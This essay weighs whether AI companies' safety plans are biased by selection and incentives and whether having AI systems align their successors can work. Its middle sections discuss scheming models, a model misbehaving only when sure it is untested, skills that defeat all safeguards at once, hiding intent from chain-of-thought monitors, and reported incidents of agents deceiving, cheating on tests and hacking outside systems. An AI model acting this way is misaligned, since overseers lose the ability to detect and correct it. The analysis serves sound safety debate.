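Vojta Kovařík's essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes several ways a company can do what almost none of its staff would choose, and selection is one of them. Kovařík imagines a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. If the company cares only about its finances, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, since it loses everything either way. If its value is proportional to its market share, it keeps 90% of its value on average by gambling, compared with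 80% by accepting the loss, so it would prefer to gamble at any risk below 20%.

The employees would presumably rather lose the market share, so Kovařík asks what could lead them to go along with the gamble. The company might hire people who underestimate the risk, or people who are too shy to object. It might keep the relevant facts in separate teams, so nobody knows enough to see the danger. Or it might fire anyone who dissents. Each employee would then know that if she objected alone, she would lose her job and a replacement would do the same work. In that case, the company could take the risk even if every employee judged it correctly, and a survey of their beliefs would not reveal the problem.

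Kovařík expects such arrangements to arise mostly without anyone planning them, because competition favours companies whose habits increase profits. He offers his list as proof that honest people can be led to convenient conclusions, and allows that the overall effect inside real AI companies may even be to encourage responsible behaviour.

An OpenAI employee who comments as leogao replied with his guesses about which routes are real. He called selective hiring "very real". He wrote that people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those inside who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. He thought the vast majority of his colleagues did not take the risk of extinction seriously. He saw little sign that keeping teams apart made people less worried. He could name only one person OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, and he called the circumstances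 complicated.

He also said that OpenAI promotes people whose work is obviously useful to the company, and that a proposal for alignment research does much better if it would also improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in a current product. He thinks this probably explains why so much work called alignment is about current models rather than AGI. If so, even an employee who reasons without bias will have a skewed body of research to reason from.

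Another commenter took a less charitable view, arguing that if OpenAI's signals about safety put worried people off applying, and those already there feel sidelined, OpenAI has in effect filtered them out. leogao agreed that it was bad for people to leave because they felt sidelined, but thought it quite different from firing them. Both have much the same effect on who ends up working at OpenAI.

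Anthropic can't be selecting for low estimates of the risk, at least among its safety researchers. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate is above 10%, would have turned down the job in the example. Anthropic may instead attract people who think that working there reduces the risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 24% could join if she thinks it would be 26% without the company, while one who puts it at 4% might refuse if she thinks it would be 3% without it.

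Another commenter on Kovařík's essay considers this at least as important as the routes Kovařík describes. Employees of AI companies often think that if their company went bankrupt, someone less responsible would gain power. The commenter isn't sure they are wrong, but finds it worrying that people at so many companies think so. This worry doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives, because if the staff of three companies each believe their own is the most responsible of the three, at least two of the groups are mistaken.

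### Telling selection from motivated reasoning

Selection and motivated reasoning can leave a company with the same beliefs. Suppose that all ten researchers had taken the job, and that over two years they lowered their estimates until the mean was 2.3%. An outsider who polled the staff would get the same average as in the earlier example, and could tell the two cases apart only by finding out what people thought before they joined. Under selection, recruits already differ from the people who turned the job down and their views stay roughly the same, whereas under motivated reasoning they start out much like everyone else and drift towards the convenient conclusion after joining.

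The outsider would have to follow individuals, because departures also change the average. If all ten join and the three most worried later resign, the average falls from 10% to 6.1% even though nobody has changed their mind. He would also need to ask people before they started thinking about a job offer, since someone might talk herself into a belief while deciding whether to accept.

Employees see unpublished results and may learn from them, so drift alone does not prove motivated reasoning. Better evidence would be that employees' views moved further than those of outsiders who had seen the same results. Kunda's review gives some reason to expect this. People who freely choose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences tend to judge it more favourably afterwards, and joining an AI company while fearing AI is such a choice. These shifts are usually partial, so a worried recruit would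 probably become less worried but not stop worrying.

Scott Alexander uses evidence of this kind in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on Astral Codex Ten. He points out that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity as early as 2013. Running Anthropic can't have caused a belief that Amodei already held. However, critics who suspect motivated reasoning are mostly concerned with a different belief, that the right response to the danger is for Anthropic to build the technology. To test whether running Anthropic led Amodei to that belief, they would need to know what he thought about building the technology before he had a company.

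### What Anthropic's employees concede

Carlsmith, whose estimate of AI risk appears above, later joined Anthropic to work on the character of its AI model, Claude. A reader asked him why he was comfortable accepting shares in the company, since he might one day conclude that further training was unsafe and lose a great deal of money by saying so. He agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He wrote that the shares might bias his judgement of whether a model is safe, or might give him a reason to act against his judgement even if they didn't bias it. He thought the problem was worst among the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence.

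He decided to accept the shares for now. He wanted to be able to give money away, but he also mentioned security, freedom and his family. He would try to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or for the shares to lose their value, and he might give them up later. He acknowledged that this would not remove the risk entirely. The sums are large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Anthropic's planned share sale could value the company at close to $2 trillion.

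Another Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their shares to charity, doubted that owning shares affected people's judgement much. They could not recall ever thinking about the shares' value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. A critic answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be suspicious. But the employee thought that a stable, prestigious job, friends' opinions and the pleasure of having inside knowledge distorted judgement far more than money did. Giving up the shares would also have changed little, because colleagues had promised so much of their own wealth to the same causes. On this account, even an unselfish person can have a strong motive to believe in their company.

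Samuel Marks, an AI company employee writing in a personal capacity, says that AI developers continue despite the danger because of "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible rivals. The commercial incentives needn't involve bias, since they can lead a company to do what its staff think unwise without changing anyone's opinion. Marks suggests that this is happening when he adds that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down". Their situation resembles that of Kovařík's company in which nobody can usefully object alone. The belief in a race is more likely to be motivated reasoning, because a reckless rival gives a company a good excuse to move fast. But the race also exists, and Marks doesn't say that his colleagues exaggerate it.

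Anthropic's reply to the controversy was about its conduct. A spokesperson told City AM, in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and favoured a lawful, verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases. Both claims could be true even if the company's staff reason badly about how much safety is enough.

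### Sincere beliefs and conflicting interests

Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' "views about AI safety are very genuinely held". He also thinks the companies are commercially vulnerable. They spend huge sums on their models and face cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, whose models customers can download and run themselves. Mozilla estimated in September that the best of these models were just over four months behind the leading American ones. Rules restricting these models might make the world safer, and would certainly help OpenAI and Anthropic.

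Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, takes a similar view. She believes the companies have real safety concerns as well as "some commercial anxiety", and calls it "very suspicious timing" that they are asking for a slowdown just as Chinese models undercut them on price. The timing is weaker evidence than she suggests, because the calls also came within weeks of the disclosure that the companies' own models had broken into outside systems. A company that cared only about safety might also have called for a slowdown then.

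Von Thun's main conclusion doesn't depend on the timing. He says governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete. A judge who owns shares in a company must step aside from its case, even if nobody can show that she would rule unfairly, because neither she nor anyone else can reliably tell whether she would. Similarly, von Thun can accept that Amodei is sincere, and even probably right, and still object to his writing the rules.

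### The same story fits the critics

The main objection to this view is that incentive stories are too easy to tell. If an AI company says the danger is small, a critic can reply that it wants to sell its product and avoid regulation. If the company says the danger is great, another critic can reply that it wants to impress investors and burden its rivals. If critics can tell such a story whatever the company says, their being able to tell one is no evidence of bias. Such stories are also easy to tell about other subjects. People who deny climate change say that climatologists exaggerate it to get grants, and nobody should change their mind about the climate on that basis.

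The critics of AI companies have incentives too. MIRI, whose leaders argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, has paid its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. If the two announced that the danger was small, many donors would presumably stop giving, and they would lose their standing among people who admire them for their warnings. Yudkowsky would also have to take back two decades of public statements. An executive who changed his mind could at least keep running a profitable company. Kahan warns in Discover that the idea of motivated reasoning ought to humble people, but won't if they see such reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

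Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he could earn as much elsewhere, and he notes that he has sharply changed MIRI's mission twice. A donor once gave him money partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Matthew Barnett, on the other side of the debate, can offer a similar defence. He co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to speed up AI, and says that he had argued publicly against the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. If someone held a belief before the money came, that is good evidence that the money didn't cause the belief. But selection would produce the same order of events, since people tend to found and join organisations that suit the views they already hold.

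Selection affects both sides. Suppose the three most worried of the ten researchers in the earlier example, at 15, 18 and 24%, go to work for an organisation that campaigns against AI companies. Their mean estimate is 19%, compared with 2.3% at the company. The remaining four, whose mean is 9%, work on other things and seldom speak about AI in public. A journalist who interviews only the company and the campaigners will report a bitter split, although the ten began with a fairly smooth range of opinion and none of them has changed their mind.

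The objection defeats a critic who only points to a salary, but it doesn't defeat more specific claims that could turn out to be false. A critic might predict that recruits' estimates of the risk will fall after they join, or that a company will rerun tests more often when its models fail them than when they pass. A company with good records could check both predictions. A critic could make the same kind of prediction about MIRI.

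Von Thun's argument still holds too, because it is about who should decide, and the two sides have unequal power to do so. MIRI's leaders may persuade people to support bad laws if they overestimate the danger, but a company's leaders who underestimate it can release a dangerous model without persuading anyone outside the company.

Carlsmith's questioner in effect suggested paying the staff who judge a model's safety in cash instead of shares, which could reduce the conflict of interest without accusing anyone of bias. Carlsmith was unsure what the rule should be. If safety staff lost their shares and got nothing in return, some good researchers would choose other work, so the company would have to make up the difference. The change also wouldn't affect the executives, who usually make the final decision on a release, unless they gave up their shares as well.

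## The view that the plans are honest and would still fail

Many critics don't dispute the honesty of the people who wrote the safety plans but think their method is wrong. Paying safety staff in cash might improve their judgement of a model, but it wouldn't give them a method for aligning the next one.

The leading companies largely share the method of having AI systems work out how to align their more capable successors. Critics often call this alignment bootstrapping. Jan Leike and two colleagues set it out in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became and thought finding one would be very difficult, so they aimed for a system that could make "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described training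 a roughly human-level alignment researcher and then asking it to figure out how to align superintelligence.

OpenAI kept the idea after its superalignment team ended, and Leike took it with him to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says in *An Alien Mind* that the company's most urgent task includes "building an automated AI researcher, iterating with it on the alignment problem".

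### The shared plan, step by step

The companies start by making present models trustworthy enough to help. Pachocki describes two ways of doing this. The first is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good actions, usually as graded by another AI against a written "spec" or "constitution". The second is to choose training texts that lead the model to think and act like a well-behaved character. The model needn't be fit for every purpose. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, says his team needs one that is "as good as us at alignment research" and aligned enough for them to trust it with the work more than they trust themselves.

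Developers then test and monitor the model. Leike's team relies on automated auditing, in which one AI sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make the target model misbehave, while another judges the transcript. OpenAI reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, add defences in case training has failed. They treat the model "as an untrusted insider", limiting its access and monitoring its actions. Anthropic aims to move towards "eyes on everything" in its own AI development by January 2027, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals.

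Next, the models do alignment research. Leike says Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and reads most of its transcripts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In August 2026 Anthropic described asking Claude to work on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. For each, Claude searched the literature, proposed a remedy, trained a model and tested it. Google DeepMind is less committed to this step. Shah and colleagues say their approach isn't mainly aimed at automating safety research but "can be specialized to that purpose".

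People have to check what the models produce. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", and expected its researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing. Other AI systems would help them find flaws. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges the point that decides the dispute.

Finally, the developers apply the research to a more capable model, which then helps align the next one. In its August experiment, Anthropic rehearsed this by having Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), describes the whole process as a chain. At each link, people and the current AI agents estimate the probability that the next agent is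 not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor.

The developers hope that each increase in capability will be small enough for the current agents to handle, but small risks add up over a long chain. If each of ten assessments has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. The odds would be better if each generation of agents did more careful research than the last, and worse if mistakes carried over. Mowshowitz worries that each generation can copy people's understanding of alignment without improving it, and he expects each copy to lose some accuracy.

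### Flaws that appear only in stronger systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that good behaviour in a weak AI system is good evidence of how a strong one will behave. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI training to the evolution of human appetites. Our ancestors had tastes that mostly led them to healthy meals on the savannah, so an observer might have concluded that they cared about eating healthily. The same tastes lead people to eat Oreos now that Oreos exist. An AI system might similarly be helpful in every situation its developers can set up, because of tendencies that would make it act differently once it could invent technologies and create new options for itself.

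Mowshowitz makes a related objection to layered defences. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking safeguards so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". He replies that the skills that get a model past one safeguard will mostly get it past the others. Suppose a misaligned model faces four safeguards that each miss it 10% of the time. It would get past all four once in 10,000 attempts if the safeguards failed independently, but once in ten if the same skill defeated them all. Mowshowitz would still use all four, but would count them as one extra chance at most.

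The companies' main reply is that capabilities grow gradually. Shah and colleagues concede that if AI jumped in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, the new system would very likely have some major problem they had failed to foresee. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't produce sudden leaps in general capability. Developers could then test their methods at every stage and would need to prepare only for the next few stages.

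Leike bases his reply on his experience in 2025. Early that year he was nervous because models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning were deceiving people and cheating on tests. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he now says "didn't age well". Over the rest of the year each new Claude model did better on the audits, and simple changes to training often worked. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, reports the same trend in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), but adds that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes of more capable models.

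This record is evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning would steadily make models worse. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose prediction is about systems nobody has built. A gradual rise in capability can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. For example, an AI system might misbehave only when it is at least 90% sure that nobody is testing it. If each version were slightly better than the last at recognising tests, developers would see nothing wrong until one version became that sure.

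Leike's team looked for this problem in Opus 4.5's internal workings and concluded that the model's awareness of being tested explained little of its improvement. But Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce.

Pachocki concedes a good deal to the critics. He calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, and says OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models carry what they learned in training into new situations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face generalised only in part, since they kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems outside their task. He also says OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any reasoning down. He hopes to compensate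 with monitors that read a model's internal activity. For now, as models become more capable, it is getting harder both to predict how they will behave and to notice when they misbehave, which is the kind of joint failure Mowshowitz fears.

### Research that nobody can check

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that alignment is one of the many problems, like sudoku, whose answers are easier to check than to find. They think a solution would require a far deeper understanding of intelligence than scientists have reached in seventy years. They also think an AI system able to supply that understanding would be clever enough to deceive people, who would struggle to tell whether its solution was correct, mistaken or a deliberate trap.

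They add that noticing flaws doesn't remove them. Developers can reject proposals until they get one with no flaws they can see, but its flaws may just be better hidden. Suppose an AI system makes 100 proposals, two of them sound, and reviewers accept both sound ones and reject 90% of the rest. They will also accept about ten faulty proposals, so a proposal that passes review is still about 83% likely to be faulty.

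Bowkis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI is trying to deceive anyone. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Alignment research is full of such tasks, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.

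When developers train AI agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss. Some will also be mistakes that people rarely make and so don't look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test.

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose that researchers start out 50% sure that a new model is scheming, then read ten papers, each of which halves the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rest on the same assumption about how models work. If that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, and the papers are worthless if it is, the probability of scheming is about 10%, a hundred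 times higher than the researchers would estimate by treating the papers as independent.

Leike answers that his team would check the work of a human-level researcher in their own field, which they could understand, and not the work of a superintelligence. He argues that if people could eventually work out how to align superintelligence, so could an automated researcher of equal ability. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that human-level researchers have made little progress so far, but speed could make a large difference. If people would need fifty years to solve the problem, a company with two years to spare would fail on its own but might succeed with AI researchers that worked 25 times as fast. Its staff would then have two years to review fifty years of research, and Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers under that kind of pressure to miss more.

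Leike also points out that researchers have found ways to measure progress on parts of alignment. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model teaches a stronger one, as people might one day have to teach a system smarter than themselves. The measure, called performance gap recovered, is the student's gain over its teacher divided by the largest gain it could have made. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 81% and the student could have scored 90% with perfect teaching, it has recovered 21 of 30 points, or 0.7. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 Anthropic used this measure to test whether Claude could develop its own alignment ideas, but the gains did not carry over to a production model. Someone still has to judge whether such a measure measures what matters, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents eventually to design the measures too.

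Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards. He thinks automated researchers might manage anyway, by trying many ideas and replicating the most interesting results many times. A reader objected in a comment on his essay that ten replications by copies of one model might be worth little more than one, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself, the reader argued, because different groups make different mistakes. The reader added that even writing code takes judgement, for example in deciding which results to plot, so reviewers can't separate out the doubtful parts and check only those.

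The objection is serious, but researchers can test how serious it is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers and counting how many the reviewers find with help from AI. They also suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can mark. They thank Leike and Hubinger, among others, for reviews and discussion.

### Whether safety research keeps up

An AI system that can do alignment research can probably also help build a more capable AI. If it speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research, dangerous systems may arrive before the methods for controlling them.

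Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect this. People working on capabilities can usually train a model, measure it and try again, whereas alignment researchers depend more on judgement. Suppose AI makes measurable work ten times as fast but doesn't speed up judgement. If judgement takes up 10% of capabilities research and 40% of alignment research, capabilities research becomes about 5.3 times as fast and alignment research only about 2.2 times as fast.

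Leike disputes the most important figure here, saying that decisions requiring research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If judgement takes up 5% of alignment research, then by the same arithmetic alignment research becomes 6.9 times as fast, and safety gains on capabilities. Capabilities research may also spend longer waiting for computing power, which extra AI researchers can't supply. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, because someone can choose the wrong problem in an afternoon and then spend a year on it.

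Even if AI could speed up alignment and capabilities research equally, a company might assign most of its automated researchers to capabilities, as it does with its human ones. If the share for alignment stayed fixed, the company would still do much more alignment research as the total grew, but whether that was enough would depend on how much harder alignment became. Resources also move easily within a company, and restricting one project doesn't by itself move them to safety. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its model GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. According to OpenAI's own figures, the computing power for training experiments on models of that class fell by 59% over the following week, and experiments on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

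Pachocki replies that alignment and capabilities have tended to advance together. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for instance, became possible only when OpenAI learned to train models that reason in words. But he doesn't promise that safety will keep up, and OpenAI writes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Pachocki wants governments or auditors to enforce safety standards that developers must meet before they go further. According to its Roadmap, Anthropic is working on ways for policymakers to target the pace of development, because automated AI research might advance faster than safety measures. By mid-January 2027 it will publish either a proposal or its reasons for not making one.

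On this view, the companies largely agree with their critics and propose to slow down when necessary, so whether their plans are adequate depends heavily on how much time and effort go into them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

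### Whether there is a second try

Most fields recover from bad judgement because somebody eventually notices the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, but their mistake did no great harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on later correction, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error. The company could hold its model back if it knew it had no solution, but a convincing, mistaken assessment would give it no reason to.

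The companies reply that they get many tries while the stakes are low. OpenAI makes this argument as part of its case for iterative deployment. Shah and colleagues propose monitoring and access limits that should prevent severe harm even if a model is misaligned. The Hugging Face attack fits this account. OpenAI's agents behaved very badly, and the company paused some of its training, tightened its research environments and then continued.

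Critics can accept all of this and still object. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could correct a sufficiently capable system, and nobody can practise on such a system. The two sides disagree about whether failures in less capable systems would teach developers what they need to know, and whether developers would recognise the dangerous level of capability before reaching it.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company whose young AI system warns its operators that it will betray them when it matures. The operators blame alarmist writing in its training data and train it to stop saying such things, until they have practically taught it to deceive them. The companies have thought about this mistake. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. Shah and colleagues also warn that using a monitor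 to train a model might teach it to conceal bad behaviour. But Pachocki says OpenAI's rule is getting harder to follow, because models' reasoning increasingly mixes with messages that the company does have to supervise.

A company could also decide in advance what would count as a warning. In December 2022, Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* invited criticism of OpenAI's plan. One reader urged the company to publish its assumptions, say what would show them to be false, and set up a way to check them and change course. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that using intelligence to align superintelligence was "not yet proven" and that later evidence could change its approach, but it did not say what that evidence would be.

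### Criticism without a motive

None of these objections depends on why a company adopted its plan. They would apply equally to a plan from someone with nothing to gain, like the retired engineer imagined earlier. Competition does affect whether the plan works, because a developer without rivals could at least take more time. But a critic can say that a company is short of time without claiming that its leaders are dishonest or biased.

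The prediction that companies will assign too few automated researchers to safety is a partial exception. It concerns what companies will choose to do, so someone who makes it may have to discuss their incentives or record. It is closer to doubting that companies will follow their plans than to doubting that the methods would work, unless a plan doesn't specify how much research to do, in which case the gap is in the plan itself.

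Several of the critics grant the companies' good faith, or at least don't question it. Mowshowitz rejects three of OpenAI's main assumptions but calls its five core principles "very good". He is in "violent agreement" that alignment methods must improve as models become more capable, and doubts only that the current ones will. One current method is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. He thinks it works well now and will get better in the short term, but he predicts disaster if a far more capable model applies a fixed set of rules to situations that the people who wrote them never imagined.

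Yudkowsky and Soares are much ruder about the companies' competence, and accuse them of ignoring obvious warning signs. But they also say "earnest people" trying hard would be unable to pick out the good ideas. They compare the companies to banks that make customers choose passwords full of odd symbols. The man who wrote the guidelines behind this practice apologised in 2017, when they were withdrawn, but banks were still following them in 2025. No bank wants an insecure website, and "there's not a clever conspiracy" behind the rule. By the same reasoning, a weak safety plan is poor evidence that the company is hiding a better one or doesn't care. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Soares strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its plan in 2022, although they rejected the plan itself. They thought writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where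 it can notice inconsistencies.

### Two meanings of "inadequate"

A critic who calls a plan inadequate may mean that it would probably fail, or that it doesn't yet contain a method for the hardest part. The reader who wanted OpenAI to publish its assumptions also made the second complaint, calling its approach "not a plan at all" but "a meta-plan". As he paraphrased it, OpenAI didn't know how to solve alignment, so it would build an AI to make people smarter and then try again.

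Company researchers readily admit that they don't have the method. Leike says that once people can no longer understand what their models are doing, many current techniques won't work in the same way, and that this "is an unsolved problem". Hubinger likewise admitted that Anthropic has no plan to align superintelligence. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work.

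None of them says that the shared plan will probably fail. Leike thinks that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He answers the charge that he has only a meta-plan by saying that his team's job is "not to align superintelligence directly" but to build the researcher that can. Similarly, a laboratory still looking for a vaccine may have a sensible research programme and a good chance of success, while another laboratory might have a complete recipe for a vaccine that doesn't work.

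The two complaints also require different evidence. A reader can often tell whether a plan contains a method by reading the plan, but to judge whether the plan would probably fail, she has to estimate how likely each step is to work. That depends on facts about AI systems that nobody yet knows.

The lack of a method for aligning superintelligence is most worrying if superintelligence might arrive before the method does. Anthropic's Roadmap says it is plausible that, as soon as early 2027, the company's models could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that work on AI. In October 2026 Anthropic retired the Roadmap's alignment goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would be most useful. This doesn't mean Anthropic has given up alignment research, since the old goal was about auditing models and keeping Claude's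 published constitution up to date, and never included finding a way to align superintelligence. But the Roadmap now has target dates for security, safeguards and policy, while under alignment Anthropic commits, at a minimum, to updating the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

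## The companies' defence of their plans

AI companies admit that they lack a method for aligning superintelligence, so they have to defend their plans on other grounds. Their leaders claim that they mean what they publish, that they have lost revenue and time as a result, and that their conduct is better than the alternatives open to them. The first claim is a response to the charge of insincerity, and the lost revenue and time are evidence for it. The third is a separate matter, because a company can take the best course open to it and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

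Dario Amodei made all three claims in October 2026, in a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate.

### Calvin's list

Anthropic shared a draft federal AI safety bill with a few congressional offices, and a version leaked to the press. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft would also have overridden parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and that Anthropic would rewrite the part on state law.

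Calvin was not satisfied and asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. He listed nine of its actions. Mowshowitz reproduces the list and Amodei's reply.

Anthropic is designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, says that Claude leads 26% of its AI development work, and spends heavily on making AI research faster. These activities give some reason to doubt its sincerity, because a company that wants AI to advance more slowly would be unlikely to invest so much in speeding it up. Amodei answered that they were ordinary business and came before his call for a slower pace. That is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but a weaker one to the worry about motivated reasoning. Anthropic still has to pay for the computing power, which will make it harder for the company to conclude that it should delay a profitable model.

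Calvin also listed version 3.0 of the RSP, which Amodei defended as giving Anthropic necessary flexibility. Another document on the list was a "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote for SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety practices. Calvin said the framework was weaker than the RSP and had no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. If so, this is a problem of adequacy, because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Amodei also defended the framework on grounds of flexibility, which explains why a company would want a weaker document but not how the document would prevent harm.

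Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the other three items better. Anthropic had written a letter to Congress saying that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and had later backed away from this claim. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place" and circulated the draft bill. The letter and the comment may reflect motivated reasoning, since both express a belief that suits Anthropic. The bill raises a question of sincerity, because Amodei had publicly asked for the government to be able to block models, while Calvin thought the draft set "an enormously high bar" for doing so.

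According to Mowshowitz, Amodei took responsibility for these mistakes but seemed to think that the right number of mistakes is not zero. This defence would be stronger if Anthropic's mistakes were as likely to hurt its interests as to help them, but all three of these helped. However, Calvin was looking for mistakes that helped Anthropic, so his list is poor evidence of how often its mistakes hurt it.

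### What Anthropic says it has paid

Amodei replied with his own list. He argued that over the same period Anthropic had taken commercially costly steps for safety, and that these "far outweigh" the items on Calvin's list.

Amodei began with SB 53, which he said Anthropic supported when AI regulation was very unpopular and doing so was politically dangerous. He added that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. This answers critics who think Anthropic's calls for regulation are for show. It doesn't settle Samin's complaint about SB 1047, which dates from 2024, before the period he was discussing.

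Anthropic's biology filters are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei, a former biologist, called this painful but necessary. Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are harmless. If 100 out of ten million biology questions are dangerous, a filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop 99 dangerous questions and about 200,000 harmless ones. A company that accepts so many wrongly blocked requests probably means what it says about biological weapons. The filters are one of the few items on Amodei's list that are directly relevant to adequacy, though only for one kind of harm.

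Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos-class models also bears on both questions. Amodei said that Anthropic had the models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. In the meantime it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. He thought that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting, but that the delay had given many companies time to secure their systems.

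Other items are about policy and customers. In June Amodei called for the government to have the power to block model releases, and he says people attacked Anthropic intensely for it. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, and it supports controls on exporting chips to China, although this has caused trouble with partners it depends on. Amodei also mentioned "the events of February 2026". Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic that month after a fight over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic took a large risk in that dispute, but it did so to limit what a customer could do with Claude, which is different from promising to hold back a model that might escape control.

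Mowshowitz accepts that these acts came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. He adds that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. If Anthropic had little choice, the act is weaker evidence of what it believes.

Amodei was right to weigh one list against the other if the question is whether Anthropic cares about safety, since people judge character by a whole record. But that comparison can't show whether the company's safety plan is adequate. Strict biology filters can't make up for a missing rule about internal use, because they do nothing to stop an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

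### The race to the top

Amodei told Calvin that much of what he criticised follows from a strategy that Anthropic has held for years, the "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to push its rivals to build AI responsibly by showing that a company can do so and still succeed. In his November essay, Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He claims that Anthropic's approach could make the overall risk from AI lower than "if we didn't exist".

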